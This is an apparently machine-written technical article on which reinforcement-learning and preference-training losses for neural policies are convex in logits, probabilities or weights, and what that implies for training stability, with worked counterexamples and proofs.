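# Convex surrogate objectives and the stability of training large neural policies

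## Losses, policies and what it means for training to be stable

A convex surrogate objective is, roughly, a bowl-shaped function that a training algorithm minimises in place of the quantity its designers care about. Many methods for training language models, and other neural networks that choose actions, minimise such functions. These losses are convex in the network's output scores, or in quantities computed from those scores, but generally not in its weights, the numbers that training changes. Some papers nonetheless argue that training is stable or converges because the loss is convex. Whether that argument holds depends on how the network's outputs vary with its weights.

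### Policies and the losses that train them

A policy gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model the situation s is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action a is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The network, with weights θ, computes one real number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, z(s,a), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

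π(a|s) = exp z(s,a) / Σ_b exp z(s,b)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 over three tokens, for instance, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In supervised fine-tuning, the network trains on example texts, and the loss for each position is −log π(a|s), where a is the token that came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step against the gradient. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method built on convexity, shows that the derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the target. If the middle token in the example above is the target, the three derivatives are about 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, so a descent step raises the target's logit and lowers the other two. The derivatives shrink toward zero as the target's probability approaches one.

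Reinforcement learning has no target text. The policy generates responses and a reward function scores them. From the scores the algorithm estimates an advantage A(s,a), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation, and it makes actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. The reward may come from a program that checks answers or from a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. Designers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, often the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective as the expected value of

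r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

for prompts x and responses y. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio log π − log π_ref, and β sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form: multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Without the penalty, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, maximising reward can collapse the policy onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

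Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, does not maximise that objective directly. It collects a batch of responses from the current policy, π_old, and then adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A)

where ρ is the probability ratio π/π_old and the clip function holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, an action with positive advantage stops contributing any gradient once its probability has grown by a fifth.

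Preference training starts from pairs of responses in which a person chose one and rejected the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that choice is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the reward and σ(u) = 1/(1+e^(−u)). Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the closed form above to express the reward in terms of the policy, so that r equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is intractable, but it cancels in the difference between two responses, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. The difference is the preference margin m, which is β times the log-ratio of the chosen response minus β times that of the rejected one. DPO minimises log(1+e^(−m)), which requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

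### What convexity guarantees

Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, defines a convex function as one whose graph, between any two of its points, lies on or below the straight line joining them. Princeton University's optimisation lecture notes (2018) set out an equivalent test for functions with second derivatives. The Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives, must be positive semi-definite everywhere, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues and the function curves downwards in no direction.

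The value of convexity is that local information becomes global. If f is convex and differentiable and x* is any point where it attains its minimum, then

∇f(x)·(x − x*) ≥ f(x) − f(x*) ≥ 0

It follows that any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so every local minimum is global too. The negative gradient is also never more than 90 degrees from the direction to a minimiser x*, so it may point to one side of x* but never away from it.

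Even on a convex loss, gradient descent is not stable at every step size. A step of size η changes the squared distance to the minimiser x* by −2η∇f(x)·(x − x*) + η²‖∇f(x)‖². The first term reduces the distance in proportion to η, but the second increases it in proportion to η², so a large enough step moves x further from x*. On the parabola f(x) = ½Lx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηL, so the iterates diverge when η exceeds 2/L. A convex function can also lack a minimiser. For example, DPO's loss, log(1+e^(−m)), approaches zero as the margin m grows but never reaches it.

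### Two meanings of "surrogate"

The older use of "surrogate" in machine learning comes from classification. The natural loss there, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) notes that its average is the error rate. This loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Practitioners therefore replace it with a convex function of the classifier's score, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1−m) or the logistic loss log(1+e^(−m)), where m is positive when the score favours the right label. The hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss, and neither is the logistic loss after division by log 2, so a low average surrogate loss guarantees a low error rate. The surrogate stays fixed throughout training. DPO's loss is a surrogate of this kind, the logistic loss for predicting which response the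 annotator preferred.

In optimisation theory, a surrogate is a temporary model of the objective. Mairal (2013), in *Optimization with First-Order Surrogate Functions*, studies algorithms that build such a model near the current weights, minimise it, and then build a new one at the resulting point. The model must match the objective in value and gradient at the current weights, and it must not be below the objective at the model's own minimum. Under those conditions, no round can raise the objective. Mairal warns in a footnote that machine learning uses the same word for a fixed convex bound.

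PPO's clipped loss is a temporary surrogate. For every batch, the algorithm rebuilds it around π_old, takes several gradient steps on it in an inner loop, and then discards it. At the start of the loop, every probability ratio is 1 and the gradient matches that of the expected advantage. But PPO's loss is not a bound on the true objective in Mairal's sense, so his guarantee of steady improvement does not apply.

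The distinction matters because convexity guarantees much less when the surrogate is temporary. Plain gradient descent is a method of this type. Each step exactly minimises a linear approximation of the objective plus a quadratic penalty, (L/2)‖θ − θ_old‖², and that sum is convex even when the objective is not. A sequence of convex surrogates is therefore no evidence that the underlying objective is convex.

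### From outputs to weights

Write g for the map from weights θ to outputs z, and f for the loss as a function of those outputs. Training minimises the composed loss f(g(θ)). The loss is output-convex if f is convex, which *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* calls "logits convexity" when the outputs are logits. The supervised fine-tuning loss has this property and PPO's clipped loss lacks it. If g were linear, the composed loss would inherit convexity from f. For a network it is not, and the chain rule shows what goes wrong. Differentiating f(g(θ)) twice gives

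∇²f(g(θ)) = JᵀHJ + Σ_j (∂f/∂z_j) ∇²g_j

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian of f with respect to the outputs, and ∇²g_j is the Hessian of the j-th output with respect to the weights. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) gives this decomposition for any convex loss.

When f is convex, the Gauss–Newton term JᵀHJ is never negative in any direction, since vᵀJᵀHJv = (Jv)ᵀH(Jv) ≥ 0 for every vector v. This term is the Hessian that would result from replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current weights. The remaining sum multiplies the gradient of the loss by the network's curvature and can take either sign, so any negative curvature of an output-convex loss comes from this sum.

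The network-curvature term disappears if the network fits every training example so well that the loss gradient at the outputs is zero, so many analyses drop it. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, argue that this is a mistake while training is still under way. They trained image classifiers with ReLU activations and with the smoother GELU, and both reached the same accuracy on ImageNet. Adding a penalty on the size of the gradient then raised accuracy with GELU and lowered it with ReLU, a difference they attributed to the network-curvature term. The result applies directly to methods that use second derivatives, as that penalty does, and only indirectly to ordinary training.

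### The smallest example

Two weights are enough to show the problem. Let the network have one output, z = w₁w₂, and let the loss be f(z) = ½(z−1)². As a function of z this is a parabola with its minimum at z = 1. As a function of the weights it is ½(w₁w₂−1)², whose gradient is

((w₁w₂−1)w₂, (w₁w₂−1)w₁)

At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, although the loss there is ½ and its minimum is 0. The derivative of the loss with respect to z at this point is −1, so increasing z slightly would reduce the loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is still zero because it is this derivative multiplied by J = (w₂, w₁), which is zero at the origin.

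The curvature split shows what kind of point this is. The Gauss–Newton term is zero along with J. The network-curvature term is the loss gradient, −1, times the Hessian of w₁w₂, which has zeros on its diagonal and ones off it. The full Hessian at the origin is therefore

[ 0  −1 ]
[ −1  0 ]

with eigenvalues +1, in the direction (1,−1), and −1, in the direction (1,1). The loss curves up one way and down the other, so the origin is a saddle. The weights (1,1) and (−1,−1) both give zero loss while their midpoint, the origin, gives ½, which breaks the chord rule directly. The promise about directions fails as well: at (0.1, 0.1) the negative gradient points straight at the minimiser (1,1) and straight away from the minimiser (−1,−1).

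Gradient descent usually escapes this saddle, but sometimes slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at w₁ = w₂ = 0.001, both weights grow by about 10% per step and take nearly seventy steps to reach 0.5. If gradient descent starts exactly on the line w₂ = −w₁, it converges to the origin.

A second difficulty is that points with an equally perfect fit can differ in stability. Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a global minimum, and the largest curvature there is w₁² + w₂². At (1, 1) this is 2, so gradient descent is stable for step sizes below 1. At (10, 0.1) it is just over 100, and the limit drops to about 0.02. The parabola in z does not show this difference because its curvature is 1 everywhere.

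Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, prove that a loss of a product of two or more weight matrices is non-convex in those matrices unless the zero map minimises it. The gradient is zero when all the matrices are zero, so if the loss were convex in the matrices, that point would have to be a global minimum. These networks have no non-linear activations, so the non-convexity comes from multiplying the weight matrices together. *Linear Speedup in Saddle-Point Escape for Decentralized Non-Convex Optimization* (2019) uses a similar model as a test problem, with the logistic loss and a small penalty on the weights, which also has a saddle point at zero.

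### Three things "converges" can mean

In its weakest sense, training converges when the gradient tends to zero. Weissmann's notes state that without convexity or some similar structure "we can only hope for convergence to stationary points", where the gradient is zero. Even this requires a limit on the step size. Under suitable regularity conditions and with small enough steps, randomly initialised gradient descent avoids, with probability one, saddles that have a direction of negative curvature. This result does not bound how long it takes to escape a saddle or rule out convergence to poor local minima.

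A stronger claim is that the surrogate reaches its global minimum. The origin in the two-weight example satisfies the weak sense but not this one. The stronger claim would follow from the weak one if the surrogate were convex in the weights, or under certain substitutes for convexity, such as the network staying close to its linear approximation. Some theorems make the claim about the network's outputs instead. *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses* (D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network's outputs approach the solution if, among other conditions, the inner loop makes enough progress on each surrogate. The paper also states that it cannot guarantee this progress in general, because each surrogate is non-convex in the weights.

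The strongest claim is that the policy becomes optimal for the true objective. This requires the surrogate's minimum to be optimal for the true objective too, which optimisation theory does not address. If the correct output in the two-weight example were 2, gradient descent could minimise ½(z−1)² perfectly and still give the wrong output, 1. The same risk arises in training from human feedback, where *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the learned reward model as a surrogate objective whose weaknesses a policy may exploit. To study the problem without paying for human judgements, researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of the human, a set-up that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits to Gao and colleagues. They can then check whether the gold score falls while the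 learned reward is still rising.

### How researchers measure stability

Stability is less precisely defined than convergence, and in practice people judge it by quantities recorded in the training logs. The most common measure is the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector at each step. A sudden rise in the norm means a large change to the weights unless the software caps it. Loss spikes, abrupt jumps in the training loss, are easy to interpret when the loss function is fixed but harder in PPO, where the surrogate changes with each batch. Reward or test accuracy is the better guide there.

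Entropy, −Σ π log π summed over the tokens, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. A fall towards zero means the policy has stopped trying alternatives, and a sharp rise means its choices are becoming random. Training collapse is a lasting drop in performance, usually alongside large gradients or an abrupt change in entropy. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* reports a PPO run with all these signs. The gradient norm began to oscillate after about 6,000 steps, and later entropy surged and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems declined.

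One run can be lucky, so careful researchers repeat training with different random seeds and report the spread; that paper used four seeds. Even a narrow spread and a flat gradient curve are weak evidence of a good policy. Softmax gradients shrink whenever nearly all the probability is on one token, whether or not that token is right, so the logs can be very smooth even when the policy has settled firmly on a bad answer.

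## Proofs about which objectives are convex, and in which variable

Whether a loss is convex depends on the variable. In a choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the expected reward equals the probability p of choosing the better action. It is linear in p, so it is both convex and concave in p. As a function of the difference z between the two logits, it is σ(z), an S-shaped curve that is neither convex nor concave.

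### Cross-entropy

For a target token a, the supervised fine-tuning loss is

−log π(a) = −z_a + log Σ_b exp z_b

The first term is linear in the logits, so all the curvature comes from the second. Its Hessian is diag(π) − ππᵀ, where diag(π) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any direction v in the space of logits,

vᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)v = Σ_b π(b)v_b² − (Σ_b π(b)v_b)² = Var(v)

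This is the variance of v_b when b is sampled from the policy. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in the logits. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* proves this the same way.

The variance is zero only when v is the same for every token, which corresponds to adding a constant to all the logits and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In every other direction the curvature is positive, but it tends to zero as the policy puts all its probability on one token. The loss is therefore convex but not strongly convex, which would require a fixed positive minimum curvature in every direction. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance never exceeds ½‖v‖².

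Many methods multiply the log-likelihood of each example by a weight, such as a reward. The Hessian in the logits does not depend on the target action, so in a given context it is diag(π) − ππᵀ times the sum of the weights there. Non-negative weights therefore preserve convexity. A single example with a negative weight has a concave loss, which falls without limit as the target action's probability approaches zero.

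*Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) replaces the loss −rπ(a), where r is the reward, with one based on −r log π(a). Since log p ≤ p − 1, the quantity −r − r log π(a) is an upper bound on −rπ(a) whenever r is non-negative, and it is convex in the logits. When r is negative, it is neither an upper bound nor convex, so the method keeps the original loss for those examples and loses overall convexity. Using advantages in place of rewards makes negative weights unavoidable, because advantages average to zero under the policy.

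### The PPO term

While the clip is inactive, PPO's loss for a sampled action is −Aπ(a)/π_old(a), in which only π(a) changes during the inner loop. The gradient of π(a) with respect to the logits is π(a)(e_a − π), where e_a is the vector with a one in position a and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives

∇²π(a) = π(a)[(e_a − π)(e_a − π)ᵀ − (diag(π) − ππᵀ)]

Multiplying by −A/π_old(a) gives the curvature of the loss in a direction v:

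(A·π(a)/π_old(a))·[Var(v) − (v_a − E v)²]

Here E v is the average of v under the policy. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* prints the same bracket but omits the factor π(a) in front. The Hessian of expected reward in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) confirms that the factor belongs there, since it reduces to the matrix above when the reward is 1 for action a and 0 for all others. Omitting π(a) does not change any signs, but it makes the curvature for a token with probability 0.01 a hundred times too large. With π(a) included, the prefactor is ρA, which equals A at the start of the inner loop however rare the action is.

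The bracket takes both signs. Suppose three actions are equally likely, A = 1 and ρ = 1:

- In the direction v = (1, 0, 0), which raises only the sampled action's logit, the variance is 2/9 and the squared deviation is 4/9, so the curvature is −2/9.
- In the direction v = (0, 1, −1), which changes only the other two logits, the variance is 2/3 and the deviation is zero, so the curvature is +2/3.

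The loss is therefore not convex in the logits, but it can be locally convex. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (v_a − E v)² is at most Var(v)·(1 − π(a))/π(a), so the bracket cannot be negative once π(a) reaches one half. For a positive advantage, the loss can curve downwards only when π(a) is below one half. A negative advantage reverses the signs, so the loss has no upward curvature when π(a) is above one half. This happens when PPO lowers the probability of a likely action that turned out badly.

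### Two actions

With only two actions, the probability of one is p = σ(z), where z is the difference between their logits. The gradient of the PPO term with respect to z is proportional to the slope of σ, which is p(1−p). If training lowers a bad action's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, p(1−p) rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the gradient nearly triples while the loss falls. It shrinks only once p is below one half. The term is therefore not convex in z, because a convex function of one variable never gets steeper as it decreases. Cross-entropy training on the other action instead has a gradient of size p, which falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

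Clipping interrupts the growth. If p starts at 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the gradient drops to zero when p reaches 0.72, where p(1−p) is about 0.20, and the next batch starts from that steeper point. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* reports the same pattern in a training run, where gradient spikes typically occurred at probabilities near 0.5.

The slope p(1−p) never exceeds one quarter, so non-convexity alone does not make the gradient explode, but dividing by π_old(a) can make it large. Suppose a bad action had probability 0.01 when PPO collected the batch, and updates from other samples raise it to 0.5. The gradient is then 0.25/0.01 = 25 times the advantage. Clipping does not prevent this, because for negative advantages it acts only on ratios below 1 − ε.

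### Why expected reward is never convex in the logits

No rearrangement of PPO's formula would make it convex, because of a general fact: a convex function that is bounded above on the whole space is constant. To prove it, suppose that f is convex and f(y) > f(x) for some points x and y. Move along the line from x through y to the point x + t(y − x), with t > 1. Since y lies between x and that point, the chord rule gives

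f(x + t(y − x)) ≥ f(x) + t(f(y) − f(x))

The right-hand side grows without limit as t increases, so f is not bounded above.

Expected reward lies between the smallest and largest reward, so the loss, which is its negative, is bounded for all logits. Unless all the rewards are equal, the loss also varies with the logits, so it cannot be convex in them. The same argument applies to the average error rate and PPO's clipped loss. It requires logits that can be arbitrarily far apart, so it does not rule out convexity in a limited region, such as where π(a) is at least one half.

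*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives a numerical example with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The logits (0, 0, 0) give an expected reward of 0.667, and (ln 9, ln 16, ln 25) give 0.518. These two expected rewards average 0.5923, but the logits halfway between give 0.5917, so expected reward is not concave in the logits.

A violation this small suggests that non-convexity need not be serious. The same paper proves that if every action has its own logit and one action is best, the gradient's length is at least the best action's probability times the shortfall in expected reward. The objective therefore has no poor local optima in this case, although progress can be very slow when the best action has low probability.

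The guarantee depends on being able to adjust each logit separately. *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making* (Chen, Gummadi and colleagues, 2019) proves that expected reward can have exponentially many local maxima even when the logits are linear in the weights. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves the same for a single context in which the actions share features. It also constructs a problem where gradient ascent stays in a poor region for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions.

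### Changing the objective to gain convexity

The usual KL penalty does not restore convexity in the logits. If π* is the policy that maximises expected reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref), the loss equals β KL(π‖π*) plus a constant. This divergence never exceeds the largest value of −log π*(a), which is finite when there are finitely many actions and all have positive probability under π_ref. The loss is again bounded and not constant, so it is not convex. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) notes that such regularisation may still help in practice by making good regions of the landscape better connected.

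Swapping the two arguments gives a loss that is convex in the logits. Up to a constant, KL(π*‖π) is the cross-entropy −Σ_a π*(a) log π(a), whose weights are non-negative and sum to one, so its Hessian is diag(π) − ππᵀ. Both divergences are zero when π = π*, but if the network cannot represent π* exactly, minimising them generally gives different policies.

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* builds its method, Logits Convex Optimization, on this substitution, with the old policy as the reference and advantages as the rewards. It also offers a squared error between the network's logits and target logits. This loss is strongly convex in the logits, and its Hessian is the identity matrix multiplied by 2 over the vocabulary size. The method's guarantee for training the weights requires a further assumption about the network.

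Chen, Gummadi and colleagues reach a similar loss by a different route. They add τ times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. The optimal policy for this smoothed objective is p̂ = softmax(r/τ), where r is the vector of rewards, and any other policy falls short of it by τ KL(π‖p̂). That shortfall is not convex in the logits, but it is never larger than

τ KL(p̂‖π) + (τ/4)‖z − r/τ‖²

which is strongly convex in them. A small value of this surrogate therefore guarantees a small shortfall, a property known as calibration. The smoothing costs less than ε in expected reward if τ is below ε/log K, where K is the number of actions. The reverse implication fails: a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while its logits are far from r/τ, so the surrogate may spend a limited network's capacity on matching numbers that do not affect the best choice.

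### Probabilities and probability ratios

Several reinforcement learning objectives are convex in the probabilities even though they are not convex in the logits. The simplest is the one-step policy-improvement surrogate

L(π) = Σ_s d_old(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A_old(s,a)

where d_old(s) is how often the old policy visits situation s and A_old is the advantage under that policy. The visit frequencies and advantages are constants, so L is linear in the new policy's probabilities. As Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning*, point out, maximising L within a suitable distance of the old policy is a convex problem. The price is bias, since a new policy would visit different situations.

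Correcting that bias destroys the linearity. The exact improvement in return is

J(π) − J(π_old) = E[Σ_t γᵗ (ρ_0 ρ_1 ⋯ ρ_t) A_t]

where the average is over episodes from the old policy, γ is a discount factor and ρ_t is the probability ratio at step t. The products of ratios make this non-convex. Suppose a task has two steps and pays 1 only if the policy chooses correctly at both, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The return is p₁p₂. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1) the midpoint gives 0.25, below the average of 0.5. Between (1, 0) and (0, 1) it gives 0.25 again, now above the average of 0. The return is therefore neither convex nor concave, for the same reason as the two-weight network with output w₁w₂. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) likewise proves, with a small example, that the return can fail to be concave in both the probabilities and the logits.

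For language models, whether the objective is convex depends on what counts as an action. If an action is a whole response, expected reward is linear in the response probabilities. If an action is a single token, the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so expected reward is again non-convex in those probabilities.

With y_t = log ρ_t, the product ρ_0 ⋯ ρ_t becomes exp(y_0 + ⋯ + y_t), which is convex in the log-ratios y_t. Multiplying it by a positive advantage keeps it convex, and multiplying it by a negative one makes it concave, so the return is a difference of two convex functions. Deshmukh and colleagues use this structure to design an algorithm. The log-ratios must still correspond to probabilities that sum to one, and the set of log-ratios that satisfy this constraint is not convex.

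PPO's clipped loss is convex in the ratio ρ. For either sign of the advantage,

−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A) = |A|·max(0, ε − sign(A)(ρ − 1)) − A − ε|A|

The last two terms are constants, and the first is a hinge loss. With A = 2 and ε = 0.2, for example, both sides equal −2 at ρ = 1 and stay at −2.4 once ρ exceeds 1.2. *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) shows that the gradients of the two forms agree and interprets the result as a classification problem. The sign of the advantage is the label, ρ − 1 is the classifier's score, and ε is the margin the score must reach. Since ρ is the new probability divided by a constant, the clipped loss is also convex in the probabilities, but the softmax prevents it from being convex in the logits.

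### Preference losses

A reward model trained on human choices usually minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))). The function log(1 + e^(−u)) is convex because its second derivative, σ(u)σ(−u), is positive. Since r_chosen − r_rejected is linear in the two rewards, the loss is convex in them.

DPO applies the same function to the preference margin m. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat it as one member of a family, GPO, in which the loss is the average of f(m) for some convex f. They require f to be decreasing at m = 0, so that training begins by raising the margin. Three members are in common use:

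- DPO uses the logistic loss, which always favours a larger margin.
- IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the squared loss, f(m) = (m − 1)², which penalises margins above 1 as well as below.
- SLiC uses the hinge loss, f(m) = max(0, 1 − m), which is flat once the margin reaches 1. The original method adds a supervised term.

The curvature of f also affects how strongly training keeps the policy near the reference. Tang and colleagues show that, for small margins, every smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. That factor is 1 for IPO and 1/2 for DPO.

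Tang and colleagues wrongly list the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^m)², as convex. It always lies between 0 and 1 and is not constant, so the boundedness argument rules it out. It is only quasi-convex, meaning that it never rises and then falls again. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a wider family of losses that need only be quasi-convex, and *DPO Unchained* (2025) calls convexity "dispensable" in its subtitle. However, quasi-convexity, unlike convexity, is not always preserved when functions are added, so the average loss over a dataset may not be quasi-convex even if the loss on each pair is.

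### DPO in the logits

Convexity in the margin carries over to the logits when both answers are single tokens that follow the same prompt. The softmax denominator then cancels:

log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) = z_chosen − z_rejected

The margin is β times this difference plus a constant from the reference policy, so it is linear in the logits and DPO's loss is convex in them. The IPO and SLiC losses are convex in the logits for the same reason. Chen, He and colleagues prove a more general version for DPO with a fixed set of responses, each with its own logit. If every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data, the loss is flat only along equal shifts of all the logits. These shifts leave the policy unchanged, so the loss has at most one optimal policy.

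Real answers have many tokens, and the margin is then a sum over all of them, which *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes as

m = β[Σ_t log(π/π_ref)(chosen token t) − Σ_t log(π/π_ref)(rejected token t)]

The denominators cancel up to and including the first token where the responses differ, because the contexts are the same. After that, each response has its own contexts and logits, so nothing cancels.

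The later tokens of the chosen response do no harm to DPO. Their log-probabilities are concave in the logits, and a decreasing convex function of a concave function is convex. The later tokens of the rejected response do break convexity. Take one such token, let p be its probability, and hold the logits at all other positions fixed. DPO's loss becomes

log(1 + Cp^β)

for some positive constant C. This lies between 0 and log(1 + C) and is not constant, so it cannot be convex in the logits at that position. With β = C = 1 and two possible tokens, logit differences of 0 and 4 give losses of 0.405 and 0.684, which average 0.545. The midpoint gives 0.632, above the chord.

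DPO is therefore convex in the logits only if the rejected response ends at the first token where it differs from the chosen one, which almost never happens in ordinary preference data. The gradients in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) show the effect on a single logit. For a rejected token in a context that only the rejected response reaches, the derivative with respect to that token's logit is βσ(−m)(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and m is the margin. The factor 1 − p grows as training lowers p, whereas it shrinks in supervised fine-tuning. Only σ(−m), which falls as the margin grows, counteracts this growth.

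The table below treats the logits as free variables, with a separate set for each context. Losses appear in the form that training minimises.

| Loss | Variable in which it is convex | Convex in the logits? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log π(a) | Logits, probabilities | Yes |
| Log-likelihood with a negative weight | None of these | No, concave |
| Negative expected reward, one step | Probabilities (linear) | No, bounded |
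| The same with penalty β KL(π‖π_ref) | Probabilities | No, bounded |
| KL(π*‖π) for a fixed target π* | Logits, probabilities | Yes |
| One-step policy-improvement surrogate | Probabilities (linear) | No, bounded |
| Negative full return, several steps | None in general; a difference of convex functions in log-ratios | No, bounded |
| PPO term without the clip | Ratio (linear) | No, but locally convex if A > 0 and π(a) ≥ ½ |
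| PPO term with the clip | Ratio (hinge) | No, bounded |
| Bradley–Terry | Rewards | Not applicable to a separate reward model |
| DPO and SLiC | Margin | Only if the rejected response ends where the two first differ |
| IPO | Margin | Only if both responses end where they first differ |

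## Proofs that extend convexity to the network's weights

A loss that is convex in a network's outputs would also be convex in its weights if the outputs were linear in the weights. Some proofs rely on networks being nearly linear in their weights around the starting values. Others change the problem so that the part being trained is exactly linear, or replace the weights with different variables.

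### Linearised networks

Near the starting weights θ₀, a network's outputs are approximately

z(θ) ≈ z(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀)

where J is the Jacobian at θ₀. If this held exactly, the composed loss would be convex, and gradient descent with small enough steps would approach the lowest loss that the linearised network can achieve, which need not be zero.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the network's width and on the scale of its outputs. Huang and colleagues use a two-layer network that shows why:

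u(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i b_i max(0, w_i·x)

The network has m neurons. The signs b_i are +1 or −1, chosen at random and then fixed. Training changes only the vectors w_i, which start at random Gaussian values. Each neuron contributes about 1/√m to the gradient of the output, so the whole gradient has a length of order 1, and moving the weights a total distance R can change the output by about R.

Suppose the m neurons share that movement equally, so that each moves by R/√m. The linear approximation fails only for neurons that switch on or off, which are the roughly R√m neurons whose input was already within about R/√m of zero. Each adds an error of at most R/m, so the total error is at most about R²/√m. Quadrupling the width halves the error without reducing how much the output can change.

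A wide network also needs the right scale for the approximation to hold. With 1/m in front of the sum instead of 1/√m, the gradient's length would be about 1/√m, so the weights would have to move a total distance of about √m to change the output by 1. Every neuron would move about as far as its own starting length, and the approximation would fail at any width. Neurons that move this much learn new features. Qi (2026) points out in *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* that this kind of analysis, usually called neural tangent kernel theory, cannot describe feature learning in networks of finite width.

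These conditions apply to training from random weights. The theory does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate for fine-tuning, which starts from pre-trained weights, although it may be.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Convergence does not require full linearity. A loss F with lowest value F* satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some μ > 0,

½‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ μ(F(θ) − F*)

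The gradient can then be zero only at a global minimum. If the curvature never exceeds M, gradient descent with step size 1/M multiplies F − F* by at most 1 − μ/M at every step. The proof does not use convexity.

For the squared error F = ½‖z − y‖² with targets y, the gradient is Jᵀ(z − y), so

‖∇F‖² = (z − y)ᵀJJᵀ(z − y) ≥ 2λ_min F

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, the neural tangent kernel. The PL condition holds with μ = λ_min wherever that eigenvalue is positive. With very small steps, the weights travel a total distance of at most √(2F(θ₀)/μ). It is therefore enough for λ_min to be at least μ within that distance of the start. Wide networks with the right scaling can meet this requirement because their Jacobian hardly changes over such a distance.

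The two-weight network z = w₁w₂ with target 1 can meet it too. Here JJᵀ = w₁² + w₂². From a start at (2, 0), where the loss is ½, every point within a distance of 1 has w₁² + w₂² ≥ 1. Taking μ = 1, the weights travel at most √(2 × ½) = 1, so they stay in that region and the loss falls to zero. Yet the loss is not convex there, since its Hessian at (2, 0) is

[ 0  −1 ]
[ −1  4 ]

which has a negative determinant and hence a negative eigenvalue. At the origin JJᵀ is zero, and no positive μ works in a region that contains it.

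This argument has two problems when applied to language models. First, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) that DPO uses does not satisfy the PL condition even as a function of the margin m. At m = 5 the loss is 0.0067 and half the squared gradient is 0.000022, and at m = 10 they are 0.000045 and 0.000000001. The ratio of half the squared gradient to the loss tends to zero as m grows, so no fixed μ > 0 satisfies the condition. Second, the weights eventually leave any fixed neighbourhood of their starting point as training drives the loss to zero.

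The other difficulty is the number of outputs. JJᵀ has one row for every logit at every position in the training data, but its rank cannot exceed the number of weights. A thousand responses of 500 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 150,000, contain 75 billion logits. For a model with 4 billion weights, λ_min is therefore zero, and the model cannot fit arbitrary targets for all the logits. Training may still reach a low loss, but this proof does not guarantee it.

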